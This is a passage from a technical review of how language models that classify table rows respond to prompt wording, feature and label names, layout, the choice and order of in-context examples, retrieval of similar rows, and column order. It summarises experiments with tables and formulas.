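None of these tasks involves a row of numbers, and vague questions probably explain less of the problem in tables. Prompts for tables usually state the task and the permitted labels, as those of Apurba and colleagues and of Bigan and Dufour do. A vague question also cannot explain why labels flipped when Zhang and colleagues shuffled the columns, since the shuffle did not change the question.

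### Task description and feature names

A feature name tells the model what a number measures, and a set of names can reveal the task as well. A table with columns for glucose, insulin and body mass index is probably about diabetes, even if the prompt never mentions the disease. Grushina and colleagues measured what names and descriptions contribute by removing them. They replaced the names with placeholders and the description with a neutral instruction to sort rows into classes 0 and 1. These are the average AUCs on their 24 older datasets, without labelled examples:

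| Model | Neither | Description only | Names only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.625 | 0.641 | 0.682 | 0.728 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.606 | 0.608 | 0.653 | 0.640 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.579 | 0.624 | 0.637 | 0.711 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.596 | 0.660 | 0.678 | 0.733 |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 0.564 | 0.589 | 0.637 | 0.677 |

Every model scores higher with feature names alone than with a description alone. Using both raises the score by 0.10 to 0.14 for the four larger models. For the smallest model, adding a description to the names slightly lowers the score.

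The table probably understates the value of the description. The neutral instruction does not define 0 and 1. In the German credit data, 1 means a good risk, but a model could just as easily take it to mean a default. Its ranking would then be backwards, and a bank using its labels would turn down the wrong people. Grushina and colleagues' scoring does not reveal this error because it gives a reversed ranking the same score as a correct one.

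Labelled examples show which rows belong to which class, so they can supply much of the context that is missing when a prompt lacks feature names and a description. For Qwen3-14B, names and description together add 0.137 without examples, 0.060 with four examples and 0.026 with 64.

When a prompt contains many examples, giving only the feature names or only the description may be worse than giving neither. GPT-4o-mini showed this pattern with 64 examples. Grushina and colleagues suggest that partial context interferes with the examples, which could happen if the names suggest one task and the example labels follow another. The evidence is weak, because with 64 examples even the full context adds only 0.032 for GPT-4o-mini, with a standard deviation of 0.038, so differences between the four prompt versions are hard to distinguish from chance. The effect does not appear without examples, where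 all five models did worst when given neither names nor description.

Partial context caused a much larger loss when the prompt contained explicit rules. This experiment used the tables that language models had invented. In each table, a row is positive if it meets any of three threshold rules. One diabetes rule, for example, requires glucose above 120 and a body mass index above 30. A short program applying these rules would label every row correctly.

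| Model | Rules only | Description only | Rules and description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.646 | 0.667 | 0.825 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.645 | 0.665 | 0.862 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.653 | 0.734 | 0.779 |

The description raised AUC by 0.13 to 0.22, but it would have added almost nothing if the models had applied the rules. The prompts without a description may also have hidden the feature names, though the write-up is unclear on this. That could explain the gain, because a model can't apply a rule about glucose if the column is called "x_1". Even with both the rules and the description, none of these models came close to a perfect score.

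Hegselmann and colleagues had already separated the effect of the names from that of the values in 2022. Starting from a plain list of names and values, they made three changes. The first removed the names. The second attached the names to the wrong values, in the same way for every row, so that an age might appear as "work hours per week". The third kept the names but scrambled the values within each column. For numeric columns, they divided the range into ten bins and swapped the bins around. These are some of the AUCs for T0 without labelled examples:

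| Table | Original list | No names | Wrong names | Scrambled values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.26 |
| Car ratings | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Diabetes | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Heart patients | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| German credit | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.50 |

Without feature names, T0 still ranked people fairly well on the income table, where many values are words such as "Master" or "private sector employee" that are clear without a heading. Its car ratings fell to about chance without the names. On both tables, wrong names reduced performance more than missing names.

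Scrambling the values had the largest effect. An AUC of 0.26 means that T0 ranked most pairs of people in the wrong order, which it could do only by responding to the false values. So T0 did use the values in the row, but two other results show that it did so unevenly. On the German credit data, removing the feature names improved the ranking. On the heart patients, T0's AUC was near chance with the true values but far from chance, at 0.23, with false ones.

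The drops in AUC show that the names and values carry information that T0 used. They are not evidence of prompt sensitivity in the sense used here, because all three edits are relevant to the task. The effects faded as Hegselmann and colleagues fine-tuned T0 on more labelled rows. On average across the nine tables, wrong names made a difference only with 16 or fewer rows.

A fairer test of sensitivity replaces a name with a synonym. In a separate dataset of insurance claims, Hegselmann and colleagues swapped the names of medical conditions for terms from other vocabularies, so that "malignant neoplasm of liver" became "liver cancer". They also had GPT-3 rewrite the names in plain language or jargon. T0's AUC for predicting death, surgery and hospital admission changed by at most 0.01. However, the three alternative vocabularies covered only 26 to 66 percent of the conditions, and the data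 are lists of diagnoses without numeric values.

Changing placeholder names between forms such as "X0" and "First_Variable" moved GPT-4o-mini's error by up to 82 percent in Liu and colleagues' regression problem, although neither name gives any information about the number beside it. With placeholders, a model cannot use what it has learned about variables such as cholesterol or income, and has only the examples to go on.

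### Label names

A label's name can affect the answer in two ways. A name like "heart disease" carries meaning, unlike an undefined 1. A name's wording may also make the model more or less likely to output it, whatever the row contains. For example, a model may favor "yes" over "present" even when they mean the same thing, because they are different tokens.

*Reasoning Under Uncertainty* (Pournemat, Rezaei and colleagues, 2025) isolates the effect of names in a probability task rather than a classification task. The models received a list of 54 possible outcomes, each with the number of times it had occurred, and had to identify the most frequent one. The names should not matter, because the answer depends only on the counts. When the outcomes were named with letters, GPT-4.1-mini was right 96 percent of the time, Llama 3.3 70B 97 percent and Qwen2.5-7B 65 percent.

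Pournemat and colleagues then replaced the letters with words from ten categories, including fruits, US states, car brands and neurology terms. GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy barely changed, Llama's varied moderately, and Qwen's fell sharply for some categories. Reassigning the same counts to different outcomes, with the names unchanged, could also change a model's accuracy noticeably.

These names describe the outcomes of a random variable, whereas a classifier's labels name the classes of a row. The task is also simpler than classification, because the prompt contains the answer and the model only has to find the largest count. If a name can interfere with this task, it could plausibly interfere with tasks where the evidence is weaker. But the best of the three models was almost unaffected, and all three date from 2025 or earlier, so the result is weak evidence of how strong the effect is in current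 models.

### Layout and decimal places

A list, a Markdown table and an HTML table can hold exactly the same names and values, so changing between them is truly task-irrelevant. Grushina and colleagues ranked five formats on each of 32 datasets, from 1 for the best AUC to 5 for the worst. Three formats used the real feature names, and two used placeholders:

| Format | Average rank, GPT-4o-mini | Average rank, Qwen3-14B |
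|---|---|---|
| Markdown table | 2.19 | 2.91 |
| HTML table | 2.62 | 2.38 |
| List | 2.75 | 2.56 |
| Markdown table, placeholder names | 3.81 | 3.31 |
| List, placeholder names | 3.62 | 3.81 |

Grushina and colleagues report that the best format beats the worst by 1.0 to 1.5 rank positions, but the worst formats are the ones without real feature names. Among the three that keep the names, the gap is only about half a position. The best layout also depends on the model and the data. For GPT-4o-mini, Markdown has the best average rank, but the plain list comes first on more datasets (34 percent, against 25 percent for Markdown). Ranks do not show how large the differences in AUC are, though Grushina and colleagues describe these differences as smaller than the effect of names and description.

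T0 was more sensitive to layout. Without labelled examples, its AUC on the income table was 0.84 when Hegselmann and colleagues wrote the rows as sentences such as "The age is 42", and 0.79 when they wrote them as a list. They attribute the difference to T0's training text, which looked more like the sentences. Fine-tuning on eight labelled rows removed the difference.

They also had other language models turn the rows into prose, which is riskier because the rewriting model can change the data. Some rewritten rows lacked features. GPT-3 added the remark "this car is a good choice" to a car whose quality T0 was supposed to judge. Descriptions from a small model trained to describe tables did even more harm, lowering T0's AUC on the income table to 0.50. A template that copies every name and value avoids this problem.

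Number format is also part of the layout. Adding a zero after the decimal point leaves the quantity unchanged but gives the model a different string of tokens and may suggest a more precise measurement. Rounding changes the correct label if the value is close enough to a cutoff, though the loss can be negligible, as it was when Liu and colleagues cut 15 digits to 10.

Units deserve more care because the same measurement can appear as very different numbers. A cholesterol level of 245 mg/dL is about 6.3 in mmol/L, the unit used in much of Europe. A prompt that contains only "cholesterol: 6.3" leaves the model to infer the unit, and a reading of 6.3 mg/dL would be impossible in a living patient.

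### Fifty wordings of one question

The best evidence that labels can stay the same when the prompt is reworded comes from Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*. They mainly study whether models can say how a row would have to change for its label to change. That question makes sense only if a model's labels are reasonably consistent, so they first tested consistency on a simple income task.

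Each row describes a US resident in 2018 by age and highest level of education, and the model chooses between "Below $50,000" and "Above $50,000". The test used all 1,920 combinations of 80 ages and 24 levels of education. OpenAI's o3 wrote 50 versions of the prompt. Llama 3.3 70B then labelled every row under each version at temperature 1, which adds random variation to any effect of the wording.

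The results can be plotted on a map with the two features, age and education, as its axes. The *decision boundary* is the line on this map where the model's label switches from one class to the other. Llama gave the same label under all or nearly all of the 50 wordings, except in a narrow band around this boundary.

Mayne and colleagues also asked Llama to change each person's age or education just enough to flip the label it had given them, and about 85 percent of these edits failed. Only 8.6 percent of the failed edits would have worked under at least one of the 50 wordings, which is a small share for so many attempts. When Zhang and colleagues rewrote real tables in six ways, 35.5 percent of the same model's labels flipped at least once.

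The two studies differ in ways that could account for much of the gap. Zhang and colleagues changed the table itself, while Mayne and colleagues changed the text around two values. The income prompt also states the source of the data, the question and both permitted answers. Its rows form an even grid that includes very unlikely people, such as 17-year-olds with doctorates, so the share of rows near the boundary may be quite different from the share of real people near it. The test therefore shows where labels are unstable, but it cannot be used to predict a flip rate for a real table.

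### Why a stable average can hide many flips

Zhang and colleagues explained their stable F1 scores by suggesting that small edits flip only borderline rows. A small calculation shows how that would work. Suppose the model gives each heart patient a probability $p$ of disease and answers "yes" if $p$ is above 0.5. It is convenient to work with the log-odds,

$$\ell = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

which are positive when the answer is "yes" and negative when it is "no". Suppose also that a new wording adds 0.41 to every patient's log-odds. The effect on four patients would be:

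| Probability with the old wording | Probability with the new wording | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.07 | No, unchanged |
| 0.30 | 0.39 | No, unchanged |
| 0.45 | 0.55 | Changes from no to yes |
| 0.90 | 0.93 | Yes, unchanged |

The rewording moves only the patients whose probability was between 0.40 and 0.50 across the threshold, so the flip rate depends on how many patients were in that range. If only 2 of 100 were, the labels look very stable, but if 20 were, the same rewording flips a fifth of the labels.

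Accuracy may hardly change in either case. Let $F$ be the flip rate, and let $a$ be the share of the flipped rows that had the right label before. With two classes,

$$\text{change in accuracy} = F(1-a) - Fa = F(1-2a)$$

If the probabilities are roughly accurate, about 55 percent of the patients near 0.45 do not have heart disease, so the old "no" was right for them. If 20 patients in 100 get a different diagnosis ($F = 0.20$) and the old one was right for 55 percent of those 20 ($a = 0.55$), accuracy falls by only 2 points.

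AUC does not change in this example because the new wording raises every patient's score without altering their order. A real rewording would affect some patients more than others, which can change the order, but AUC would still not reflect the part of the shift that all patients share. So the small standard deviations that Hegselmann and colleagues found do not rule out a high flip rate, and the modest differences between layouts in Grushina and colleagues' study are compatible with the many flips that Zhang and colleagues counted.

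The income map supports this account, since the unstable labels were all near the boundary, but another result does not fit it. With ten examples drawn from the exponential data, renaming "X0" to "First_Variable" left GPT-4o-mini with an error as large as that of always guessing the average, which a small, uniform shift could not cause. When names are uninformative and examples are few, a task-irrelevant edit can apparently change the predictions for most rows, including those far from any boundary.

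## Effects of which labelled examples are shown and in what order

A hospital with labelled records for 100 heart patients has to decide which records to put in the prompt, how many, and in what order. Even four records can be chosen in about 3.9 million ways, and each set can be arranged in 24 orders. Experiments often change both the examples and their order at once, because a new random draw usually produces different rows in a different order.

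It helps to keep them apart, because only a change of order is task-irrelevant. New rows are new evidence, and any method may reasonably change its answer in response. Suppose the hospital twice draws two patients with heart disease and two without, at random, and looks only at cholesterol:

| | No heart disease | Heart disease | Cut-offs that fit | Label for a patient at 245 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
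| Draw A | 198, 252 | 271, 310 | Between 252 and 271 | No |
| Draw B | 187, 216 | 238, 289 | Between 216 and 238 | Yes |

All eight labels are correct, but cholesterol doesn't separate the two groups cleanly, since the patient at 252 is healthy and the one at 238 is not. A decision tree fitted to these rows would also switch from "no" to "yes" between the draws, so some of the flips come from having only four rows. But if the label changes when the hospital lists draw A in a different order, the language model is the cause.

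### The commonest label and the latest one

In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) described two biases that the examples can cause. *Majority label bias* is the model's tendency to repeat the label that most of the examples have, and *recency bias* is its tendency to repeat the labels nearest the end of the prompt. They tested GPT-3 on texts such as film reviews, with a few labelled examples in the prompt. When the prompt listed three positive reviews and then one negative one, the smallest version they tested labelled nearly 90 percent of new reviews negative, so recency bias outweighed majority label bias. Reordering four examples could move that version's accuracy from 54.3 to 93.4 percent.

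These biases mostly push the probabilities for all inputs in the same direction. With one prompt, GPT-3 labelled too many reviews positive, but raising the probability threshold for a positive label from 0.50 to 0.68 would have made it 94 percent accurate.

A preference for the most common label in the examples is reasonable when the examples reflect how common each label is among the cases to be labelled. Half the reviews in the test were positive, so a lopsided set of examples misled the model, but examples from a hospital may match the real frequency of each outcome. Nine of the ten patients in Bigan and Dufour's sepsis prompt survived, and if most new patients survive too, the model should favour survival. Recency bias is unjustified when the order of the examples is arbitrary.

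Researchers are still trying to correct both biases. Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Self-Improving In-Context Learning*, sort the existing remedies into choosing better examples, choosing a better order, and adjusting the output probabilities. But the last position is not always the most influential. Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, gave three small models 32 example reviews and replaced either the first 16 or the last 16 with misleading ones:

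| Model | First 16 replaced | Last 16 replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 95.2% | 92.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 91.5% | 98.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 89.0% | 96.2% |

Qiu and colleagues conclude that smaller models are especially sensitive to recent examples, but this was true only of Llama-2-7B, the oldest of the three models. The other two lost more accuracy when the misleading examples came first, including when 24 or 28 examples were replaced.

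Liu and colleagues looked for a cause by measuring Llama-3-8B's *attention*, the weight the network gives each earlier token when it computes the next one. The first and last of ten examples got more attention than those in between, and the pattern was similar with 20 examples. This fits the finding that either end of the list can matter most, but it is only suggestive because an example can get a lot of attention without changing the answer.

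### Choosing the rows compared with ordering them

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, measured the effects of selection and order separately. For each task they drew ten sets of examples and tried each set in ten orders. To make "the same order" meaningful for different sets, they sorted every set by a fixed rule and then applied the same ten shuffles. If $a_{i,j}$ is the accuracy with set $i$ in order $j$, then

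$$\text{order sensitivity} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} \text{sd}(a_{i,1}, \ldots, a_{i,10})$$

$$\text{selection sensitivity} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10} \text{sd}(a_{1,j}, \ldots, a_{10,j})$$

where sd is the standard deviation. Across 15 models, order sensitivity averaged 0.0197 and selection sensitivity 0.0225, only 14 percent more. With a standard deviation of about 2 points, the best and worst of ten orders typically differ by about 6 points. Four of the models show how much the balance varies:

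| Model | Order | Selection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0119 | 0.0155 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.0277 | 0.0393 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.0157 | 0.0262 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.0234 | 0.0198 |

Both measures include the effect of the particular combination of examples and order, since some orders may suit one set of examples and not another. If $\sigma_o$, $\sigma_s$ and $\sigma_c$ are the standard deviations due to the order alone, the set alone and the particular combination, the squared sensitivities to order and set are roughly $\sigma_o^2 + \sigma_c^2$ and $\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_c^2$. A large $\sigma_c$ would make the two sensitivities similar even if $\sigma_o$ and $\sigma_s$ were quite different.

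The tasks were also all text and mathematics, such as news topics, exam questions and word problems. A model can already recognise a sports story, so the examples mainly indicate the task and the labels. In a table with uninformative names, the model has to infer the cut-off from the rows, as in draws A and B. The choice of examples may well matter more there, but this study cannot show whether it does.

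Li and colleagues also scored 128 random orders on labelled development questions and kept the best. On the classification tasks, the order they kept was 99 percent as accurate on new questions as whichever of the 128 did best on those questions. About 250 development questions were enough for this. The method would be little help to a hospital with ten labelled patients, and one with 250 could fit a conventional classifier instead. The best order for one set of mathematics problems did not carry over to another set, where it did about as well as a random order.

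### Telling the model that order does not matter

A simpler remedy is to tell the model to ignore the order. Liu and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o-mini on their linear prediction problem. They reversed the examples and added a sentence after them stating that they were in no particular order. These are the mean absolute errors on the exponential data, with the change from the original prompt in brackets:

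| Examples | Original order | Reversed | Reversed, with the added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.875 | 1.480 (69%) | 1.261 (44%) |
| 20 | 0.772 | 1.019 (32%) | 0.890 (15%) |
| 500 | 0.783 | 0.798 (2%) | 0.828 (6%) |

The sentence helped with 10 and 20 examples but left much of the effect in place. With 500 examples it made the difference larger.

However, Liu and colleagues did not add the sentence to the prompt with the original order. Adding it may change the predictions whatever the order. With 500 examples, it might raise the error to about 0.83 in both orders, in which case the instruction to ignore the order would be working. A proper test would add the sentence to both prompts and compare the predictions row by row. Even so, an error of 1.261 with ten examples is far worse than the original 0.875, so the sentence is no substitute for a method whose predictions do not depend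 on the order.

### How many examples to show

More examples usually help a conventional classifier, but the evidence for language models is mixed. In Grushina and colleagues' benchmark, 64 examples gave clearly better rankings than none. But on Liu and colleagues' normally distributed data, GPT-4o-mini's error was 0.92 with ten examples and 0.93 with 500, although 500 rows are more than enough to estimate ten weights. In the 2021 tests, going from no examples to one lowered GPT-3's accuracy on a 14-topic classification task from 36.0 to 25.9 percent, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to the model repeating the label of that example.

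Han and Bruckner (2025), in *Automatic Demonstration Selection for LLM-based Tabular Data Classification*, propose a way to choose the number automatically. The idea is to find out how many clusters the rows form and show one row from each. Their method first serializes every row and measures how many tokens two rows share. If $A$ and $B$ are the rows' sets of tokens, the similarity is

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

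It then links each row to its ten most similar rows, which produces a network. A matrix called the normalized Laplacian describes the links, and its eigenvalues $\lambda_1 \leq \lambda_2 \leq \ldots$ indicate how many clusters there are. If the network consists of $d$ completely separate pieces, exactly $d$ eigenvalues are zero. In real data the pieces are not quite separate, so the method looks for the largest jump:

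$$d = \arg\max_i\,(\lambda_{i+1} - \lambda_i)$$

Finally, it sorts the rows into $d$ clusters and picks one row at random from each. The tokens depend on the model, so the number of examples does too.

The method chose three examples for a table of iris flowers with three species, which is a sensible number. For a table of wines, also with three classes, it chose five examples for two of the models but only one for Llama-3.2-3B, and one example cannot show what the other two classes look like. It chose 42 or 45 examples for a table on contraceptive choice.

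Han and Bruckner tested three small models on eight tables, comparing their method of choosing examples with choosing the same number of rows at random. Their method had the higher macro-averaged F1 in 9 of the 24 comparisons, the lower in 9, and the same score in 6. They describe its results as stable and close to the best that random selection achieves with a well-chosen number of examples. The scores are too low to show much about which method is better. The highest was 0.49, with randomly chosen rows, and their method never scored above 0.37. Mistral-7B scored 0.00 on the iris data, where random guessing would give about 0.33. A score this low suggests that many replies matched no permitted label, and better examples may not fix that.

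Token overlap is also a crude measure of how similar two numbers are. Llama's tokenizer turns 245 and 246 into two different tokens, so by this measure they are no more alike than 245 and 900.

### Showing the most similar rows

For each new patient, a hospital can retrieve the most similar labelled patients as examples, instead of using the same examples for everyone. Apurba and colleagues' intrusion-detection system does this with network flows. Retrieval removes some of the randomness in choosing examples, since the same patient always gets the same ones. But it requires a definition of similarity, and different definitions retrieve different examples.

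Wang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Vote*, use the distance

$$d(x,z) = \sqrt{\sum_{j \in \text{numeric}} (\tilde{x}_j - \tilde{z}_j)^2 + \sum_{j \in \text{categorical}} \mathbf{1}[x_j \neq z_j]}$$

where $\tilde{x}_j$ is the value of feature $j$ after subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The division puts features on a common scale. If cholesterol has a standard deviation of 50 and age one of 10, a gap of 20 in cholesterol counts as 0.4 and a gap of 20 years as 2.

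In one experiment, researchers retrieved the eight nearest labelled rows for each new row in 19 public tables and gave them to a language model. To separate the value of retrieval from the value of the model, they also let the same eight rows vote on the label, with closer rows getting more weight. This vote is a version of the nearest-neighbour classifier, a standard method that needs no language model.

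When the eight rows came from the full training set, the vote was right 85.5 percent of the time and Gemma3-27B was right 85.3 percent of the time. Gemma3-12B, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B were 1.9 to 3.5 points behind the vote. Having more rows to choose from mattered far more than the choice of predictor. When the eight rows came from only 16 candidates, the vote and Gemma3-27B both scored about 73 percent. Showing more rows made less difference. Going from four rows to eight raised the vote's accuracy by 0.8 points, and going to 16 lowered it by 0.2.

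When no more than four of the eight neighbours had the same label, three of the four language models beat the neighbours' vote, Gemma3-27B by 3.6 points. When five, six or seven agreed, all four models did worse than the vote, because they overruled it more often when it was right than when it was wrong. Qwen3-8B lost 9.9 points when five agreed. The prompts also listed the nearest row first, so the least similar example was next to the new patient. A model with recency bias would give that example the most weight, so the reverse order might have narrowed the gap between the models and the vote.

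### Why similar text is a poor guide to similar numbers

Many retrieval systems measure similarity with *text embeddings*. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. This works well for finding a paragraph about heart disease, but two serialized patient records share nearly all their words because every row repeats the same feature names. The medically important difference may be in a few digits, and the embedding is not guaranteed to put 199 closer to 201 than to 119. It also doesn't account for how much a feature typically varies.

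Wang and colleagues replaced their numeric distance with a text embedding and repeated the experiment on the full training sets:

| Predictor | Numeric distance | Text embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted vote | 85.8% | 69.9% |
| Gemma3-12B | 84.2% | 68.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.6% | 58.4% |

The vote gained nearly 13 points with numeric distance when the pool grew from 16 candidates to the full training set, but only 2 points with the embedding. The larger pool surely contained closer patients, but searching by embedding seldom retrieved them.

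Counting characters has a similar weakness. *TabGemma* (2025), a method for predicting from large tables, splits the text of each cell into short runs of characters and compares those, which is fast enough for millions of rows. But if the runs are two characters long, 245 becomes 24 and 45. It shares 45 with 345 and nothing with 250, so 345 looks closer.

The retrieval rule in *Scalable In-Context Learning on Tabular Data via Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2025) uses a distance designed for tables, which puts the features on a common scale and gives more weight to those that predict the label. It measures predictive value in two ways, one of which is linear correlation. Each measure produces its own distance, and the nearest rows under each distance fill half of the prompt. Without such weights, a rule for choosing examples to predict heart disease could treat two patients as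 similar because they match on several unrelated measurements.

### Retrieval in a system of several agents

Sanatizadeh, Fatemi and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, tested retrieval as part of a larger system. The system calls GPT-4o in turn to analyse the features, propose new ones and predict the label, and a retrieval step supplies examples. The tests included six tables released after GPT-4o's training cutoff. Retrieval was the most consistently helpful part of the system, while the feature steps helped on some tables and hurt on others.

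The fairest test of retrieval compares ten retrieved rows with ten random ones, five from each class. The AUCs below are averages over five runs, next to a single run of AutoGluon, a toolkit that trains and combines many conventional models on the full training set:

| Table | Ten random rows | Ten retrieved rows | AutoGluon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student depression | 0.824 | 0.827 | 0.912 |
| Postpartum depression | 0.573 | 0.886 | 0.997 |
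| Employee satisfaction | 0.858 | 0.898 | 0.946 |
| Students' use of AI tools | 0.510 | 0.523 | 0.485 |
| Rental prices | 0.943 | 0.991 | 0.998 |
| Admission to intensive care | 0.741 | 0.720 | 0.915 |

Retrieval helped a great deal on postpartum depression, modestly on employee satisfaction and rents, and little or not at all on the other datasets. AutoGluon still did better on every dataset except the one on students' use of AI tools, where no method did better than chance. The size of the gain on postpartum depression is uncertain. With five retrieved rows instead of ten, the system's AUC was 0.774 in one run and averaged 0.920 over five others, though all six runs used temperature 0.

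To test whether better retrieval would close the gap, Sanatizadeh and colleagues then replaced their embedding with a more capable one from OpenAI. AUC changed by at most 0.019 on any table. They conclude that retrieval is not what limits performance and that GPT-4o uses the examples poorly. But both embeddings compare rows as text, so the test doesn't show whether numeric distance would have retrieved much better rows. The results of Wang and colleagues suggest that it might, and that a simple vote among those rows would then be a serious alternative to GPT-4o.

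### When correct examples lower accuracy

Correct examples can still make the answers worse, as Qiu and colleagues showed with the misleading film reviews. They edited ordinary reviews to reverse their sentiment, for example by changing "I can say" to "I can't say" in front of praise, and updated the labels to match. Every example was therefore correct, but the model still had to classify ordinary reviews.

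Llama-3.1-8B was right 98.2 percent of the time with 32 ordinary examples and 66.0 percent of the time with 32 edited ones. Accuracy fell much less when the examples were replaced with neutral facts, such as the sun rising in the east, so having fewer useful examples does not fully explain the loss. Qiu and colleagues argue that the model learned a pattern from the edited reviews and used it where it did not apply. The largest Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 models were almost unaffected.

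Something similar could happen with patients. A hospital might take all its examples from a specialist clinic, where even people with low cholesterol tend to have heart disease. Every label would be correct, but the examples would suggest a cholesterol cut-off that is too low for the general population.

Wang and colleagues tested balanced examples directly on 19 tables. They chose eight of the 32 nearest rows, with the labels split as evenly as possible, instead of taking the nearest eight. Accuracy fell from 84.2 to 76.7 percent for Gemma3-12B and from 82.6 to 72.0 percent for Qwen3-8B, and both models did worse on every table. This is partly because balancing replaces close rows with more distant ones. It also makes a rare class look common. On PC3, a table of software modules, few of which have defects, Gemma3-12B's accuracy fell by 21 points. Draws A and B, which each have two healthy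 patients and two sick ones, would carry the same risk in a hospital where heart disease is rare.

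## Effects of the order of the features

Changing only the order of the features should not change the label, a property known as *permutation invariance*. A patient's age, for example, is equally informative at the start of a row and at the end. In *Large Scale Transfer Learning for Tabular Data via Language Modeling*, Gardner, Perdomo and Schmidt (2024) define tabular data partly by the principle that any reordering of a table's rows or columns still represents the same dataset.

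To state it exactly, let $s$ be the serialization rule, $g$ the model, and $(F_j, x_j)$ the name and value of feature $j$. For every permutation $\pi$ of the numbers 1 to $d$,

$$g\big(s[(F_{\pi(1)}, x_{\pi(1)}), \ldots, (F_{\pi(d)}, x_{\pi(d)})]\big) = g\big(s[(F_1, x_1), \ldots, (F_d, x_d)]\big)$$

Reordering the features shouldn't change the label, provided that each value keeps its own name and any labelled examples in the prompt use the same new order. Logistic regression meets this requirement because it adds one term per feature, and the order of the terms doesn't affect the sum.

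Checking the requirement exhaustively for a language model is feasible only for short rows, because $d$ features have $d!$ orders. The heart patient's four features have 24 orders, ten features have 3,628,800, and the 20 features in Bigan and Dufour's sepsis prompt have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸.

### Why reading in sequence matters

Most language models, including the Llama family, process each token using only that token and the ones before it. If a row begins "age: 54, cholesterol: 245", the model processes 54 without the cholesterol value, but processes 245 with the age available. Swapping the two features reverses this. The model can use the whole row to produce the label in either order, but its internal representations of the values differ.

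The network also needs to represent word order, since "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contain the same words. Llama models do this with *rotary position encoding* (RoPE), which makes the attention between two tokens depend on how far apart they are. Moving the age to the end of the row brings it closer to the question. Training may teach the network to ignore such differences in tables, but the design doesn't guarantee this.

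### Shuffling the columns of real tables

Gardner and colleagues ran an early test on many tables with TabuLa-8B, a version of Llama 3 8B that they had fine-tuned to predict one column of a table from the others, using 4 million tables collected from the web. They chose 32 prediction tasks at random, shuffled the columns of each, and compared accuracy between the shuffled and original orders with 0, 8, 16 and 32 labelled examples.

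Accuracy was slightly lower with shuffled columns, and the confidence intervals overlapped at all four settings. This overlap does not rule out a real loss. Each setting had at most 4,096 test rows (at most 128 per task), and with that many rows, two 95 percent intervals can overlap even if accuracy fell by 2 points. The test also measured only accuracy, which can stay the same even when shuffling changes the labels of individual rows.

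Gardner and colleagues suggest that the drop occurs because people put columns in a helpful order. For example, a table may begin with the date, and a table of share prices may put the day's high next to its low, which could make it easier for a model to combine them. If so, shuffling removes the small amount of information in the original order. They did not test this hypothesis.

Newer results allow a rough check, because reversing the columns keeps neighbouring ones together, while shuffling usually separates them. Zhang and colleagues did both on their ten tables, without labelled examples. They tested the models described earlier and three more *decision models* of the same kind as GPT-6 Luna Decisions: Jev, Clef and Kev-27B.

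| Model | Labels flipped by reversing | F1, original order | F1, shuffled | F1, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 15.2% | 52.2 | 52.5 | 55.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 15.1% | 44.0 | 46.3 | 40.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 23.1% | 62.5 | 60.3 | 62.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 19.9% | 61.2 | 57.0 | 57.5 |
| Jev | 17.5% | 52.1 | 51.6 | 52.8 |
| Clef | 17.6% | 58.4 | 57.8 | 59.4 |
| Kev-27B | 15.7% | 55.2 | 54.8 | 54.7 |

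Shuffling the columns lowers F1 by an average of 0.8 points across the seven models, and reversing them lowers it by 0.3. This matches the hypothesis, but sending the same prompt again moved F1 by up to 0.7 points for some models, and two models did better with shuffled columns than with the original order. Any benefit from the human order is small on these tables. Reversing the columns also changes about as many labels as shuffling them.

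Clef and Kev-27B were both trained from Qwen3.8-27B, so comparing them with Qwen shows what that training changed. Renaming the permitted labels flipped about 25 percent of the labels Qwen assigned, but only 5 to 7 percent of those Clef and Kev-27B assigned. Changing the column order still flipped 15 to 18 percent of the two trained models' labels. Training a model to choose among fixed answers evidently made it less sensitive to how the answers are written, but did little to reduce its sensitivity to how the row is written.

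*Enhancing Tabular Learners with Context-Aware Semantic Embeddings* (2026) reports a result that looks more reassuring. In its method, CASE, a language model turns rows into embeddings and a separate learner predicts from them. The design is sensitive to column order in principle, but average accuracy on one benchmark stayed within 0.2 points of 81.0 percent across five orders, and a statistical test found no difference between them. These averages over many tables could still hide flips, just as F1 does. The language model also doesn't choose the label, so the result is only weak evidence about direct label prediction.

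### More attention at both ends of the list

Liu and colleagues looked inside Llama-3-8B for a cause. Their measure adds up the attention that the model gives to one feature while it writes its prediction. For the values of feature $i$ in a prompt with $K$ labelled examples, it is

$$\text{attention}(i) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{v \in V_{ik}} a_{tv}$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens in the prediction, $V_{ik}$ is the set of tokens in the value of feature $i$ in example $k$, and $a_{tv}$ is the attention from the prediction's $t$-th token to token $v$, averaged over the network's 32 attention heads. Dividing by the number of output tokens keeps long predictions from counting more. A second version does the same for feature names, and a third for whole examples.

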